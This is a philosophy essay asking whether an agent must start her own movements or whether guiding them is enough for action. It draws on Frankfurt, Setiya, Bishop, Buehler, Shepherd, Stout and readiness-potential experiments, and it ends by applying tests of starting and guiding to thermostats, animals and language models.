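Silverstein's main complaint about the book supports this limit. He points out that rationalists are interested in the reasoning that leads people to act, and that a theory of the attitudes accompanying an action does not cover that reasoning. Earlier attitudes could thus start the action on Setiya's theory.

The same-state reading may even be defensible. Suppose a man believes on Monday that his exam is tomorrow, and on Tuesday that it is today. It is natural to say that he has believed the same thing all along and has merely kept track of the date. Likewise, when noon arrives, the woman's intention to walk at noon may become her belief that she is walking. If this is a single state, it both started her walk and made it intentional. Setiya could reply that a belief about what one is doing now is a different state from a belief about what one will do, but he would need an argument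 about how to count mental states, because the difference in timing is not enough to show that there are two.

The sleepwalker is a better test of the movement reading because she did not decide to start walking. Once she wakes up and heads for the water, she has the desire-like belief, which keeps her going and would turn her round if she remembered that the tap was broken. Setiya's account of acting for a reason does not depend on how her legs began to move, so it implies that she is now walking to the kitchen intentionally, although she did not start the walk. Anscombe's question also gives the right result, since the sleepwalker can now say why she is going there.

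This conclusion depends on Setiya's account having no condition about starting the action. Defenders of the initiation requirement will say that he should have included one, but they would then have to explain what the sleepwalker lacks when she answers "to get some water". They could instead accept that she is acting intentionally and say that, since waking, she has been starting each step herself.

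## Whether guiding a movement is itself a series of things the agent starts

If the sleepwalker starts each step once she is awake, then guiding her walk consists of starting steps, and her case does not separate guidance from initiation. A defender of initiation can argue the same way about any takeover case. If the agent corrects the movement after taking over, she starts each correction. If she never corrects it, the movement goes as it would have gone without her, and it is hard to see what she contributes that could make it her action. The defender concludes that guidance without initiation never makes anything an action.

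### Ten corrections or none

Suppose the parked car that a van nudges into motion rolls down a long, straight road. The driver has taken the wheel and wants to keep to a line a metre from the kerb, but she steers back to it only when the car is 30 centimetres off. Assume that each correction takes no time. If nothing pulls the car sideways, she makes no corrections. If the road tilts so that the car drifts 5 centimetres a second, she corrects it every six seconds, or ten times a minute.

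According to the dilemma, the driver starts ten things on the tilted road and contributes nothing on the level one. Yet she watches the same line on both roads and is equally ready to turn the wheel, so the difference between ten and none comes from the road. If the number of starts measured how far the journey was her doing, she would be more of an agent in a car with badly aligned wheels, because it would need more corrections. The defender can reject that measure and say that one start is enough, but then he has to explain how much of the journey is her doing if she touches the wheel only once.

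The number of corrections also depends on how much error she tolerates. If the car drifts at *v* centimetres a second and she tolerates an error of *d* centimetres, she makes 60*v*/*d* corrections a minute. At a drift of 5 centimetres a second, she makes 30 corrections a minute with a tolerance of 10 centimetres and 300 with a tolerance of 1 centimetre. Either way, the corrections add up to 300 centimetres a minute. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, they merge into a steady pressure on the wheel and can no longer be counted.

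### Starting a turn of the wheel and starting a journey

One reply to the dilemma is that the van started the car's journey down the road, even if the driver started ten turns of the wheel. If that journey is the movement in question, no number of turns will satisfy the movement reading of the requirement. The defender has shown only that the driver started something, and Cook Wilson's argument about originating already implied that the agent starts something in every action.

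The defender may answer that only the turns are her actions. If each turn does take half a second, she acts for five seconds of the minute and just sits in a moving car for the other fifty-five. On this view, a driver who released the brake himself and makes the same ten corrections is driving home, while she is performing ten short actions with gaps between them. This isn't absurd, since a lot of what is true of people depends on their history. But a passenger who got in halfway down the hill could not tell which of them was driving, and neither could the drivers if they had forgotten how their cars started moving.

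The reply also raises a problem for the other side, because corrections do not always add up to a larger action. A driving instructor with dual controls may correct a learner's line ten times in a minute while the learner is still driving. Similarly, an editor who moves ten commas in a letter has not written it. The woman in the rolling car seems different because nobody else is steering and her own purpose determines the right line. But this explanation relies on an account of what makes guidance the agent's own.

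The defender might do better to say that the driver started something larger than a turn of the wheel. The van set the car rolling, but when she took the wheel she started *steering the car home*, which nobody had been doing before. The pushed skier likewise started skiing when she caught her balance.

This answer is attractive, but it leaves very little of the initiation requirement. All guidance begins at some time. If its beginning always counts as the agent's starting something, then nothing that Frankfurt or Setiya would call an action could fail the requirement, and the two sides would agree about every case. To disagree with Frankfurt and Setiya, the defender has to say what an agent must do to start guiding, beyond coming to guide. He could require a decision to take over. But suppose a father pushes his daughter's bicycle along a street with one hand on the handlebars. He loosens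 his grip little by little, and by the last house she is steering. She need not have decided to take over, and her control may have begun at no particular moment, but it would be strange to deny that she is steering on purpose.

### Corrections that nobody notices

The supporter of guidance can also deny that control must consist of separate corrections, each with a beginning. Steady pressure on the wheel is one example of control without them. Reaching for an object is a better test, because researchers have measured it closely.

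In a 1986 experiment, Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc asked people to point at a light, and sometimes moved the light while a person's eyes were jumping towards it. People see poorly during such jumps, so they did not notice that the light had moved. Their hands still went to the new position, even though they could not see them.

The hand does not seem to stop and set off again in such cases. Desmurget, Turner and colleagues found that the early part of a reach poorly predicts how accurately it will end, which suggests that people correct it on the way. They also found that the hand speeds up and slows down in much the same pattern with or without a correction, whereas a second movement added to the first might be expected to leave a bump in that pattern. Other experiments shift the apparent position of the hand during a reach. People respond after a roughly constant delay,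 however early or late the shift, as one would expect if the brain uses visual information throughout the movement.

But a smooth movement does not prove that the commands behind it are continuous. An arm is heavy and muscles respond slowly, so a rapid series of small commands might produce the same path, just as three hundred small turns of the wheel would keep a car almost straight. The experiments are evidence against the idea that people guide a reach by a few distinct corrections, but they do not rule out many tiny ones.

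But tiny commands may not help the defender much, because he needs the *agent* to start each of them. The person whose hand followed the light did not know there was anything to correct. If she still started the correction, starting something requires so little that it is hard to say why people don't start the widening of their own pupils. If she did not start it, she guided her hand to the light through adjustments she did not start, so guiding a movement is not a series of things the agent starts.

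The supporter of guidance has a similar problem. Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping*, treat such adjustments as automatic. If they are, perhaps a mechanism in the person, rather than the person herself, guides her hand. Frankfurt would say that the mechanism's activity is her guidance, but he needs a way to distinguish this mechanism from the one that controls her pupils. Philosophers who appeal to executive control try to explain the difference.

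Some theories of action treat control as a process. Schlosser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Wayne Wu's theory that an agent's exercise of control consists in an intention causing an action while perceptual attention guides the process. As described, this process need not divide into separately started parts. Someone who accepts such a theory can say that the driver on the tilted road controls the car throughout the minute, and that the ten turns are merely the moments when her control is easiest to see. But they must also accept that she is exercising control between the turns, when she does nothing to the car.

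The participants in the reaching experiments also started every reach themselves, so the results concern how people correct actions they have already begun. A defender of the movement reading can accept all of these results. In a closer test, a machine would start moving a person's arm and she would then take over.

### The minute on the level road

On the level road, the driver makes no corrections. She resembles Frankfurt's coasting driver, and someone who thinks guidance is enough can appeal, as Frankfurt did, to her readiness to intervene. Perhaps that readiness helps explain why the car stays on course, even though the readiness itself causes nothing.

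Whether the driver's readiness to correct the car's course explains its movement depends on what needs explaining. Suppose an acrobat crosses a tightrope above a net and never slips. The net explains why she would have survived a fall, but not why she reached the other side. Similarly, the driver's readiness explains why the car would have stayed on course even if the wind had picked up. Since there was no wind, the road and the wheels alone seem to explain why it did stay on course.

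One can reply that we often care whether a result was secure, not only whether it happened. An airline passenger wants to know that the plane landed safely because the crew had it under control, not because the weather happened to be good. That is reasonable, but it means the driver can share her contribution with people who are not driving. If the passenger beside her is just as ready to grab the wheel, he also makes the result secure.

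Another answer is that the driver is doing things even when her hands are still. She looks at the road, compares the car's position with the line and finds nothing to correct. These events really happen, and they could have led her to turn the wheel. But somebody on the pavement may be watching the car just as carefully without guiding it. Only the driver can turn the wheel in response to what she sees, so this answer also depends on what she would do if the car drifted.

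The supporter of guidance could concede the level-road example. He could say that a driver who never touches the controls is letting the car roll, perhaps as a deliberate omission, and claim only that active guidance is enough for action. This reply seems to concede the least. It gives up an example that Frankfurt relied on, but Setiya needs only some cases in which guidance is enough without initiation, and he can still use the skier who turns and the sleepwalker who heads for the tap.

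The concession does mean he has to answer the first half of the dilemma, about the agent who does make corrections. His best replies are that the corrections are distinct from the journey, and that people do not start all of their corrections.

### Who starts a spontaneous movement?

The dilemma assumes that an agent starts her corrections in some clear sense. Experiments on the simplest voluntary movements make it less clear what starting a movement involves.

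Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, had participants watch a spot going round a clock face and report afterwards where it was when they first felt the urge to move. To check how well participants could time an experience, the researchers also had them report when they felt a touch on the skin, delivered at unpredictable moments. The brain signal the researchers recorded, the readiness potential, came before the urge even in series of 40 movements that participants described as entirely spontaneous.

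Libet concluded that such movements can begin unconsciously, but he proposed that the person can still consciously veto them before they happen. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* gives the example of someone who feels an urge to hit another person and holds back.

If Libet were right, every spontaneous movement would be something like a takeover case. A process in the brain would begin the movement, and partway through, the conscious agent could let it continue or stop it. The view that agents must start their own actions would then be hard to defend, at least if starting has to be conscious. But being able to veto a movement is much less than guiding it, as the examples of the sneeze and the physiotherapist showed. Libet's evidence for the veto was also indirect, since it came from people who knew in advance what they were going to stop. They prepared to move at an agreed time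 and then refrained.

The timing result may also not apply to every kind of choice. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* mentions experiments in which the readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but not before more deliberate ones. A driver who corrects her line has a reason to turn the wheel now rather than five seconds later, so she may be unlike someone who flexes a finger whenever they feel like it.

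The best-known challenge to Libet's interpretation is Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene's *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012). It proposes that a movement begins when drifting activity in the brain's movement areas happens to cross a threshold. In the model, this activity gets a small constant push, gradually leaks away and is subject to random noise. Researchers average only the stretches of activity that led up to a movement. Since each of these stretches must have ended at the threshold, the average shows a gradual rise.

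Schurger and his colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people, each of whom made 50 movements. They chose the model's settings to fit how long people waited before moving, and the same settings also reproduced the shape of the brain signal in the 14 people who showed one. Then they ran 150 more trials per person in which a click might sound at an unpredictable moment, and the participant had to press a button as soon as it did. If the activity is always drifting, people should respond faster when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, in the half second before the click, the signal had built up more on trials with fast responses than on trials with slow ones. People could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, and the researchers excluded the trials, about 4 per cent, in which participants said they had been about to move anyway.

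On this model, the commitment to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. On average, these participants reported the urge at close to that time, so the brain does not decide long before the person knows. Schurger and colleagues say that the signal could reflect random fluctuations, but that their experiment does not prove that it does.

The model leaves at least three candidates for the start of the movement: the chance fluctuation that grew, the crossing of the threshold, and the participant's earlier decision to do what the experimenter asked, which brought the activity nearer to the threshold. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* asks what a conscious decision to move *now* could contribute if the moment of crossing is random. One answer is that it need not contribute the timing. In an example from Schurger and his colleagues, a man who has put a cup of coffee within reach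 will take a sip sooner or later. He takes it on purpose even if noise in his brain settles the exact second. A defender of initiation can say that he started the sip in the sense that matters, but then starting consists partly in getting ready beforehand, and the man did not choose when he began.

More recent work has not settled what the signal is. In a 2021 experiment, *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants saw the size of their readiness potential after each movement and tried to reduce it. The researchers found no evidence that participants could do this while moving voluntarily. The signal may be an unavoidable part of such movements, but it could also be background noise, which people cannot suppress either. *Probing for intentions*, from 2025, reports that the early part of the signal does not reflect people's awareness that they are preparing to move, and describes its role in starting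 actions as still contested.

### Stopping what has already begun

Libet's veto at least suggested an experiment. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) had people play a game against a computer. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review by some of the same researchers, describes the game. Ten people sat in front of a light with a button on the floor. They won a point for pressing the button with a foot while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light had turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a computer to recognise the brain activity that preceded each person's movements, and it turned the light red when it predicted a press. People won a point in about two out of three trials during the random stage,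 but in only about one out of three against the trained computer.

The brain signal began more than a second before the leg muscles became active, but people could usually cancel the press if the light changed at least 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity. Some of the apparent cancellations may have been false alarms, in which the person had not been about to move. But at least some were real, because the researchers found a separate sign of preparation in the brain on these trials that was absent when the light had turned red at random.

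If the light changed later than that, people could no longer stop themselves from starting to move, but in some trials they still stopped the foot before it pressed the button. For a fraction of a second, then, a person could not prevent the start of her movement but could still control how it ended, which separates starting from guiding more clearly than any other result in these experiments.

The participants wanted to press the button and began to do so themselves, so this is still not guidance without initiation. They lost the ability to cancel a movement they had already started. They were also reacting to a light, and part of the 200 milliseconds is the time it takes to see the light change and get a command to the leg. The figure therefore does not show when a person becomes committed to moving. Using another method, Matsuhashi and Hallett found that people could no longer hold back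 once the action was about 130 milliseconds away, according to an article also called *Probing for Intentions*.

Experiments on stopping also raise a question about what counts as a start. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* reports one experiment in which ten people had to respond to a cue with a finger, but hold back if a stop signal followed. They held back about half the time. In 53 per cent of those trials, their muscles had already produced a small burst of activity, about half as strong as in a completed press. In 2024, *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found a comparable limit by measuring how hard people pressed on a sensor. They could still stop after their grip had begun to ease, but not once the force had fallen below a certain level.

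The people whose muscles twitched started to press the key if a movement starts with the muscle, but not if it starts when the finger moves. If it starts in the brain, some of those whose muscles didn't twitch may have started too. The recordings give the time of each event, but they don't establish which one the initiation requirement is about. A defender of the requirement has to choose one for a reason that doesn't come from the recordings.

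The same is true of the driver. If researchers could record every command her brain sends to her arms during the minute on the tilted road, they might find that she never stops adjusting the wheel. The defender could then no longer say that her steering consists of ten things she starts. But the recording could look the same for the driver who had released the brake himself. If one philosopher says that only he is driving home, and another says that both of them are, they disagree about how much it matters who set the car rolling before the recording began.

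## What makes guidance the agent's own

Even a recording of every command that reached the driver's arms would not show whether she or some mechanism inside her was steering. Frankfurt distinguished a person's own guidance from guidance by a mechanism in her body, such as the one that widens her pupils, but he did not explain the difference.

Suppose a woman is reading in a room that is getting colder. Receptors in her skin and brain respond to the cold, a control system in her brain compares her temperature with a target of about 37 degrees Celsius, the blood vessels in her skin narrow, and she eventually starts to shiver. She then reaches for a cup of tea. Her brain uses signals from her eyes and the nerves in her arm to compare the position of her hand with that of the cup, and her muscles move her hand toward it. Both processes use feedback to correct errors, and both usually reach their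 goal, but only the reach is something she does. Someone who thinks that guidance is enough for action has to explain why. They cannot say the difference is that she started the reach but not the shivering, because on their view an action need not start with the agent.

Her ability to intervene in the reach is not enough either, as the case of the physiotherapist showed. *Agentially Controlled Action* makes this point with breathing. Normally, a system in the brainstem tracks the carbon dioxide in a person's blood and adjusts the depth and rhythm of her breaths. She can also take a deep breath on purpose, which involves the motor cortex as well, and she will do so if she feels short of air. She is therefore ready to correct her ordinary breathing, much as Frankfurt's driver is ready to brake, yet few people would call every ordinary breath her action. Di Nucci has replied that this control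 is too limited, since nobody can stop breathing for good. The essay answers that a determined person could probably refrain from swallowing indefinitely, or take over her own posture, yet both normally go on without her doing anything.

Similarly, the woman in the cold room could put on a jumper, but that does not make the regulation of her temperature her own doing.

### An intention that lasts as long as the movement

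Causal theorists say the reach is hers because her intention guides it. *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (Aguilar, 2020) examines John Bishop's version of this answer, which has three conditions.

1. *Sensitivity*: the movement corresponds to the content of the intention, so that a different intention would have led to a correspondingly different movement.
2. *Sustained causation*: the intention goes on influencing the movement while it is under way.
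3. *Feedback*: information about how the movement is going returns to the system that controls it, which adjusts the movement.

Bishop thinks sustained causation is the most important of these. On his account, the agent's motor system temporarily forms a *servosystem* whose function is to bring about the intended movement. A servosystem uses feedback to keep its output on target.

The reach meets all three conditions. If the woman had intended to push the cup away, her hand would have moved differently, and if she dropped her intention halfway, her hand would stop. Her temperature regulation meets only the feedback condition. Her muscles keep shivering however much she wants them to stop. During a fever, her body's target temperature rises, and she may shiver without intending to, even though she is already hot. If she puts on a jumper to get warm, her intention guides that action, and the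 change in her temperature is a result of it.

Bishop needs a further condition for cases that involve two agents. In one such case, a surgeon has cut the nerves to the woman's arm. He reads her intentions off a screen, moves her arm by remote control to match them, and corrects it whenever it strays. The movement depends on her intention throughout, but the surgeon makes the corrections. Bishop therefore requires that the agent's own "central mental processes" register the feedback and respond to it.

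The first of Aguilar's two challenges is to identify what does the guiding. An intention is a mental state, and Aguilar thinks it implausible that a single state could take in information, work out a correction and send it to the arm. If the servosystem does this, we need to know which part handles the information, and then the same question arises about that part. The central processes might do it instead, but Bishop says very little about what they are. Aguilar worries that they play the role of an unexplained agent inside the theory, although Bishop set out to explain agency without agent-causation.

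The regress is less of a problem than it looks, because in a feedback loop one part can measure, another compare and another make the correction, without any part overseeing the rest. Aguilar considers dividing guidance among parts in this way, but he doubts that this would tell us where the agent's control is located. His doubt seems right, because the work of keeping the woman warm is also divided among several parts. The division therefore explains how guidance is possible without explaining what makes it hers.

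The second challenge concerns the content of the intention. Causal theorists identify the guided action by matching a movement to what the agent intends. If the woman intends simply to pick up the cup, thousands of different movements would match, so her intention does not account for the precise path and grip that her hand needs. If she instead intends one exact path, and her hand follows the cup when somebody jogs the table, her movement no longer matches her intention, even though she guided it well. Aguilar mentions Elisabeth Pacherie's proposal that the content is *dynamically indexical*, meaning roughly that it refers to this very movement as it develops. He thinks the proposal needs more detail.

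One could also divide the content between two levels. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, quotes Mele as allowing that low-level representations of a movement's path may help explain actions. The woman's general intention would then concern the cup, while other states in her would specify the angle of each finger and change as the cup moved. This seems a good answer to the problem about content, but as Buehler points out, many of these detailed states belong only to the motor system and not to the person, so something still has to explain why guidance that depends on them is hers.

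Aguilar thinks that causal theories, despite their problems, are better off than their rivals, because guidance can't be explained unless some mechanism links the agent to what she guides.

Bishop's three conditions concern only how the agent's intention is related to the movement, so they do not require her to have formed the intention herself. He does say that the servosystem comes about "once the agent forms a basic intention", which suggests that she must start something if forming an intention is something she does. The conditions would work equally well, however, if he had written "has" instead of "forms". He also says that the servosystem may "produce or maintain" the movement, and an intention can maintain a movement that something else produced. Mele's theory is less flexible, because he lists initiating action among the functions of intentions, and his proposed account of direct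 control requires the intention to trigger the movement as well as sustain it.

### The executive system

Buehler wants to explain when guidance belongs to the whole individual. He starts with visual attention, which people and other primates direct only some of the time. A macaque looking for raspberries guides his attention from one part of a bush to another. If a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of his view, it captures his attention, and he does not guide that shift.

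Psychologists explain these shifts with two systems. The *exogenous* system responds only to physically conspicuous things. It works quickly, is very hard to suppress, and often operates regardless of what the animal expects or is looking for. The *endogenous* system can respond to any kind of stimulus, and the animal's goals, expectations and intentions typically shape its activity. Both systems assign priorities to places on a kind of map of the scene, and attention moves to the place with the highest priority. The exogenous system alone can explain a captured shift, even when it interrupts a search. Buehler infers that the animal's guidance cannot consist in the exogenous system's activity.

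He argues that guidance of attention goes together with control by the *executive system*, which coordinates information and processes from different parts of the mind. It has three main functions:

- *switching* from one task to another;
- *maintaining* relevant information in working memory, the short-term store that people use while carrying out a task;
- *inhibiting* distractions and habitual responses.

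Psychologists identify these functions from how people perform in experiments, so Buehler's proposal does not depend on where in the brain they occur. Other research supports a link between these functions and visual search. Han and Kim, for example, found that people search less efficiently when they are also using working memory for something else. Damage to the visual cortex would disrupt a search too, but it would also disrupt many captured shifts of attention, so we could not use that effect to identify what makes a search guided.

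In this paper, Buehler claims only that executive control realises primates' guidance of visual attention, and suggests that it is at least part of what guidance is in primates generally. According to *Agentially Controlled Action*, his later papers hold that the executive system constitutes the individual's ability to control attention. The system's activity counts as the individual's own because it integrates the work of the other systems, and it is unclear how there could be agency without such integration.

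When the woman reaches for her tea, she switches from reading to reaching, keeps the tea in mind while her hand moves, and ignores the phone that lights up beside the cup. Her body regulates its temperature without any of this, even while she is asleep, and doing a hard crossword in her head will not make that regulation less accurate.

Buehler's appeal to the executive system improves on Bishop's appeal to central mental processes, because psychologists can test what the executive system does. Its weak point is the step from integration to ownership. Parts of the brain also coordinate breathing, heart rate and temperature, but that does not make their work the person's own. Buehler has to say that the right kind of integration brings together what the person sees, remembers and wants, which is plausible but needs an argument. His account is also less clear about habits. If the woman is so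 absorbed in her novel that she sips her tea without thinking, her executive system may contribute very little, yet she is still drinking.

Executive control doesn't guarantee that things go right, either. In Browne's version of Davidson's example, the nervous climber could be holding in working memory the thought of dropping his partner, and that thought could loosen his grip. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) raises this kind of objection against Wayne Wu, who explains an agent's control by how intention directs attention. Shepherd argues that naming the mechanisms involved in control doesn't explain what it is for them to work properly.

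Buehler describes switching as giving up one task and "initiating another". A creature with an executive system can therefore start tasks, which satisfies the capacity reading of the initiation requirement. But maintaining and inhibiting do not start anything, and the executive system could control a movement it did not start. The woman would switch to the task of guiding her hand, starting that task in the same thin sense in which the pushed skier starts skiing when she catches her balance.

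*Agentially Controlled Action* also describes Chandra Sripada's theory, which leaves less room for guidance without initiation. Sripada holds that people control a movement by continually choosing among options, and that each decision takes a few hundred milliseconds. If every decision starts something, guidance is a series of small initiations, and someone who thinks agents must start their own actions can accept the theory.

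### Success that the agent could repeat

Shepherd explains control by how reliably an agent does what she plans to do. He uses the term *plan-state* for an intention or any similar state that represents something as to be done and helps to move the agent towards it. His main definition compares her behaviour with her plan across a suitable range of circumstances, in all of which the plan-state plays a causal role:

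*degree of control = the proportion of those circumstances in which her behaviour matches the plan closely enough.*

In Shepherd's example, Bill throws darts in a hundred different circumstances and intends to hit the bullseye each time. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. He lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control over these less exact results is 0.46 and 0.82. The figures would change if we included circumstances in which he was tired or someone was shouting. Shepherd therefore thinks that an agent has a degree of control only relative to a particular plan and range of circumstances.

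Having control is different from exercising it on a particular occasion. Shepherd describes Frankie, a poor baseball player who intends to hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits one. The result matches his plan, but if the ball had come in an inch higher or a little faster, he would probably have missed. Shepherd says that to exercise control, an agent must do something within her normal range for the circumstances, and what she does must come about by a causal route that leads to such results often enough. Frankie's home run fails this test, although he has some control over swinging the bat.

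The woman's reach easily passes the test of repeatable success, because she could pick up the cup from most parts of the table, in poor light or with a sore wrist. But her body regulates its temperature even more reliably, keeping within about a degree of its target in summer and winter, whether she is awake or asleep. Bill throws darts less consistently than that, so if repeatable success were all that mattered, she would have more control over her temperature than he has over his darts.

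Shepherd avoids this result by requiring that a plan-state belong to the agent and not just to a system inside her. The target for her body temperature belongs only to such a system. But he says he relies on an "intuitive understanding" of the difference, so his account measures how much control an agent has without fully explaining what makes that control hers. Buehler's account may be able to supply the missing explanation, and Shepherd's may be able to supply a standard for when the executive system is working properly.

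Reliability may also be too weak a standard. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce random movements. Any movement will make the angel fall, so it succeeds whenever it intends to fall, and Shepherd accepts that it causes its fall in the right way. The same reasoning seems to apply to Davidson's climber if he trembles and lets go every time he intends to drop his partner. Shepherd can say that the climber planned to open his hand and that trembling doesn't match this plan. But if the plan was only to make the rope slip somehow, Shepherd's account seems to imply that the trembling carried it out.

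Control in Shepherd's sense does not always involve guidance either, because good odds can also make success repeatable. He considers a man who will win money if he throws two dice and gets anything but a double six. The man has a 35 in 36 chance of winning, but he cannot influence the dice once they leave his hand. Mele and Paul Moser, who discuss the example, say that he has no control over the result. Shepherd compares him with a basketball player who has done everything he can and still sometimes misses, and sees no clear reason to treat them differently, though he admits that this is unintuitive.

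Shepherd's definitions do not require the plan-state to start the behaviour. Suppose a machine starts the woman's arm moving in a hundred different directions, and each time she takes over and tries to bring her hand to the cup. If she succeeds 90 times, her control over reaching the cup in these circumstances is 0.9. These successes count the same under the definition as successes in movements she started.

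### Reasons that bear on the movement itself

Suppose a man goes to a shop because he can buy milk there. Many causal theorists hold that this fact affects what he does only by giving him a belief, which combines with his desire for milk to make him move. In *Internalising Practical Reasons*, Rowland Stout (2004) objects that reasons would then have their effect before the man gets up. Reason would play no part in turning his belief and desire into behaviour, which is the stage at which something gets done.

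Stout holds instead that the man acts in response to the fact that he can buy milk. The man himself changes things, and the fact need not push him to do so. In the same way, the distance between two planets helps to explain the force between them but does not pull them together.

Stout also has to explain how people act on false beliefs. He describes a football referee who blows the final whistle after 85 minutes because he thinks 90 have passed. This is a mistake because the rule requires him to blow when 90 minutes are up, not when he believes they are. According to Stout, to say that the referee has this belief is to say that his process of acting works on the assumption that 90 minutes have passed, not that he takes the belief into account as an extra reason.

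The reach for the cup fits this picture well. If the woman sees a wasp in the tea, she stops, and if the cup is hot, she takes it by the handle. These facts affect how her hand moves during the reach, not just the intention she had beforehand. The way her body regulates its temperature is different. The cold can explain both why she is shivering and why she is putting on a jumper, but it gives her a reason only for putting on the jumper. If she were hiding from a burglar, she would have an excellent reason to keep still, but she would go on shivering.

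A defender of Stout must still explain what responding to a fact as a reason involves. Shivering is a response to the cold, and it benefits the woman. Stout speaks of a "way of justifying" behaviour that is causally at work in the person, but we would need to know what it means for one to be at work in her reach and not in her shivering. The experiments in which people's hands followed a light that had moved also pose a problem for him. If believing something is working on the assumption that it is so, these people seem to have believed that the light was in its new position, although they had not noticed it move. Stout could say that the reach as a whole is a response to reasons and that these small corrections are not.

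His view requires more of agents than Frankfurt's, which counts a spider's walking as action even though the spider cannot justify its behaviour. But his view does not require agents to start their own actions. The skier who was pushed can turn to avoid a tree, and the tree is a reason for that turn no matter who set her moving.

### An intention that someone else put there

These accounts can be tested on a case in which an agent neither starts her movement nor forms the intention that guides it. Suppose an engineer has hidden a device in the woman's body. It sends her hand towards the cup, a tenth of a second later gives her the intention to pick the cup up, and then switches off. From then on, her hand follows the cup if it slides, and she draws back if she sees a wasp. The movement has to start before the intention is implanted because, if the intention set her arm going, a standard theorist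 could say that she had started the reach.

People often acquire intentions without doing anything to form them. When the phone rings, a man may intend to answer it without having decided to. This is a problem for a defender of initiation, who might object that an intention makes an action the agent's own only if the agent formed that intention. If forming an intention always had to be the agent's own action, it would require a further intention, which the agent would also have to form, and so on, much as Ryle argued about acts of will. Even if some special kind of act could stop this regress, the man who answers the phone would still be a counterexample, unless he performed such an act without noticing.

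On Bishop's three conditions, the woman guides her hand once she has the intention. She would not be guiding it if the device stayed on and worked out the corrections, because her own central processes would then not be responding to the feedback. On Mele's account of direct control, the intention came too late to trigger the whole reach, although it might trigger the part that follows.

For Buehler, whether the guidance is the agent's own depends on whether the implanted intention affects her behaviour through her executive system. The guidance is hers if she keeps the intention in mind, ignores distractions because of it and can give it up for something more important. If the device instead steers her hand without involving this system, she is more like a patient with *anarchic hand syndrome*, whose hand seems to carry out complex actions that the patient does not recognise as her own.

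Shepherd's account of intentional action also allows that she picks up the cup intentionally, provided that she could do so reliably in such circumstances. He says he is not trying to deal with cases where the mental state has a deviant *history*. He adds that *voluntary* control requires that nothing compel the agent to acquire or carry out the plan. An intention she could not refuse may well count as compelled, and her reach would then be intentional but not voluntary.

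How Stout's view applies here depends on what she does next. If she draws back from the wasp because it might sting her, a reason is influencing her movement. If she would put her hand in the wasp's way no matter what she saw, reasons no longer play the role that his view requires.

An action can be intentional even if someone else is to blame for it. If the woman hands a guest poisoned tea because of a similar implant, the engineer is to blame, which may make the action seem to be the engineer's. But she can still have acted intentionally, just as someone who is slipped a drug that makes her hungry eats a sandwich on purpose, though the craving is not her fault. Hunger normally leaves a person free to decide whether to eat, while the implant produces the intention without a decision. This difference matters most if the woman cannot give up the intention afterwards. If she can drop it as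 easily as any other, it is hard to see what else she needs in order to be the one guiding her hand.

With the small change to its wording, Bishop's account allows guidance to be enough without initiation, as do Buehler's and Shepherd's. Stout's does too if the agent is responding to reasons, but Mele's account of direct control does not. The four accounts that allow it do not count mere feedback as the agent's guidance, and they already exclude the regulation of body temperature. A defender of initiation could add to any of them the condition that the agent must have started the movement, but would need a reason other than excluding such regulation.

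## What each answer implies for deciding whether a system is an agent

Whether something is an agent depends on what it can do, not on whether it started a particular movement. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, a being is capable of agency if and only if it can act intentionally. A chess player who has fallen asleep on a train is still an agent, and so was the skier while she was flailing. A system may therefore be an agent because it can start actions, even if it did not start what it is doing now.

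The movement reading and the capacity reading of the initiation requirement disagree about the skier's descent, but both exclude a system that can never start anything. If an agent must start each of its actions, then anything that can act must be able to start something. Someone who thinks guidance can be enough has no such reason to exclude the system. On this view, a creature that only guides movements and never starts them might be an agent, and so might a machine that does nothing until someone switches it on.

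### Four tests and seven cases

So far, initiating a movement has meant that the *agent* makes it begin. We can't use this definition to decide whether something is an agent, because we would need to know the answer before applying it. The four tests below therefore describe starting and guiding in terms that a machine could satisfy.

- *Starts this process*: a change inside the system sets the process off, and nothing outside triggers it at the time.
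- *Can start some process*: the system is able to set off some process in this way, whether or not it set off this one.
- *Guides the process*: while the process is under way, the system corrects departures from a target, or would correct them if they occurred.
- *Guides it through its own attitude*: the target comes from something like an intention or a desire, which belongs to the system as a whole.

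Three of the seven cases involve a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. In one case, it answers a single question. In another, an employee asks it to find a fault in a company's billing software, and it works for hours, opening files, running the software and rewriting parts of it. In the third, a timer starts it every night to look for new faults.

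| | Starts this process | Can start some process | Guides the process | Guides it through its own attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm clock ringing at seven** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Thermostat keeping a room at 20 degrees** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Bacterium swimming towards sugar** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| **Spider walking across a floor** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| **Model answering one question** | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
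| **Model repairing software on request** | No | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| **Model that a timer wakes each night** | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |

The alarm clock passes both tests of starting, because its own mechanism sets off the ringing. So a system needs very little to start something in this weak sense. This is consistent with the initiation requirement, which makes starting necessary for action but not sufficient. The thermostat shows that a system can also guide something with very little. We can predict what it will do from its wiring just as well as by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees.

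A bacterium swims whether or not sugar is nearby, and the sugar only affects how often it changes direction. People disagree about whether the bacterium has an attitude of its own, because on most accounts it has no beliefs or desires, yet nobody set its target for it. The spider's case depends on whether spiders have intentions, and some research on their cognition suggests they do.

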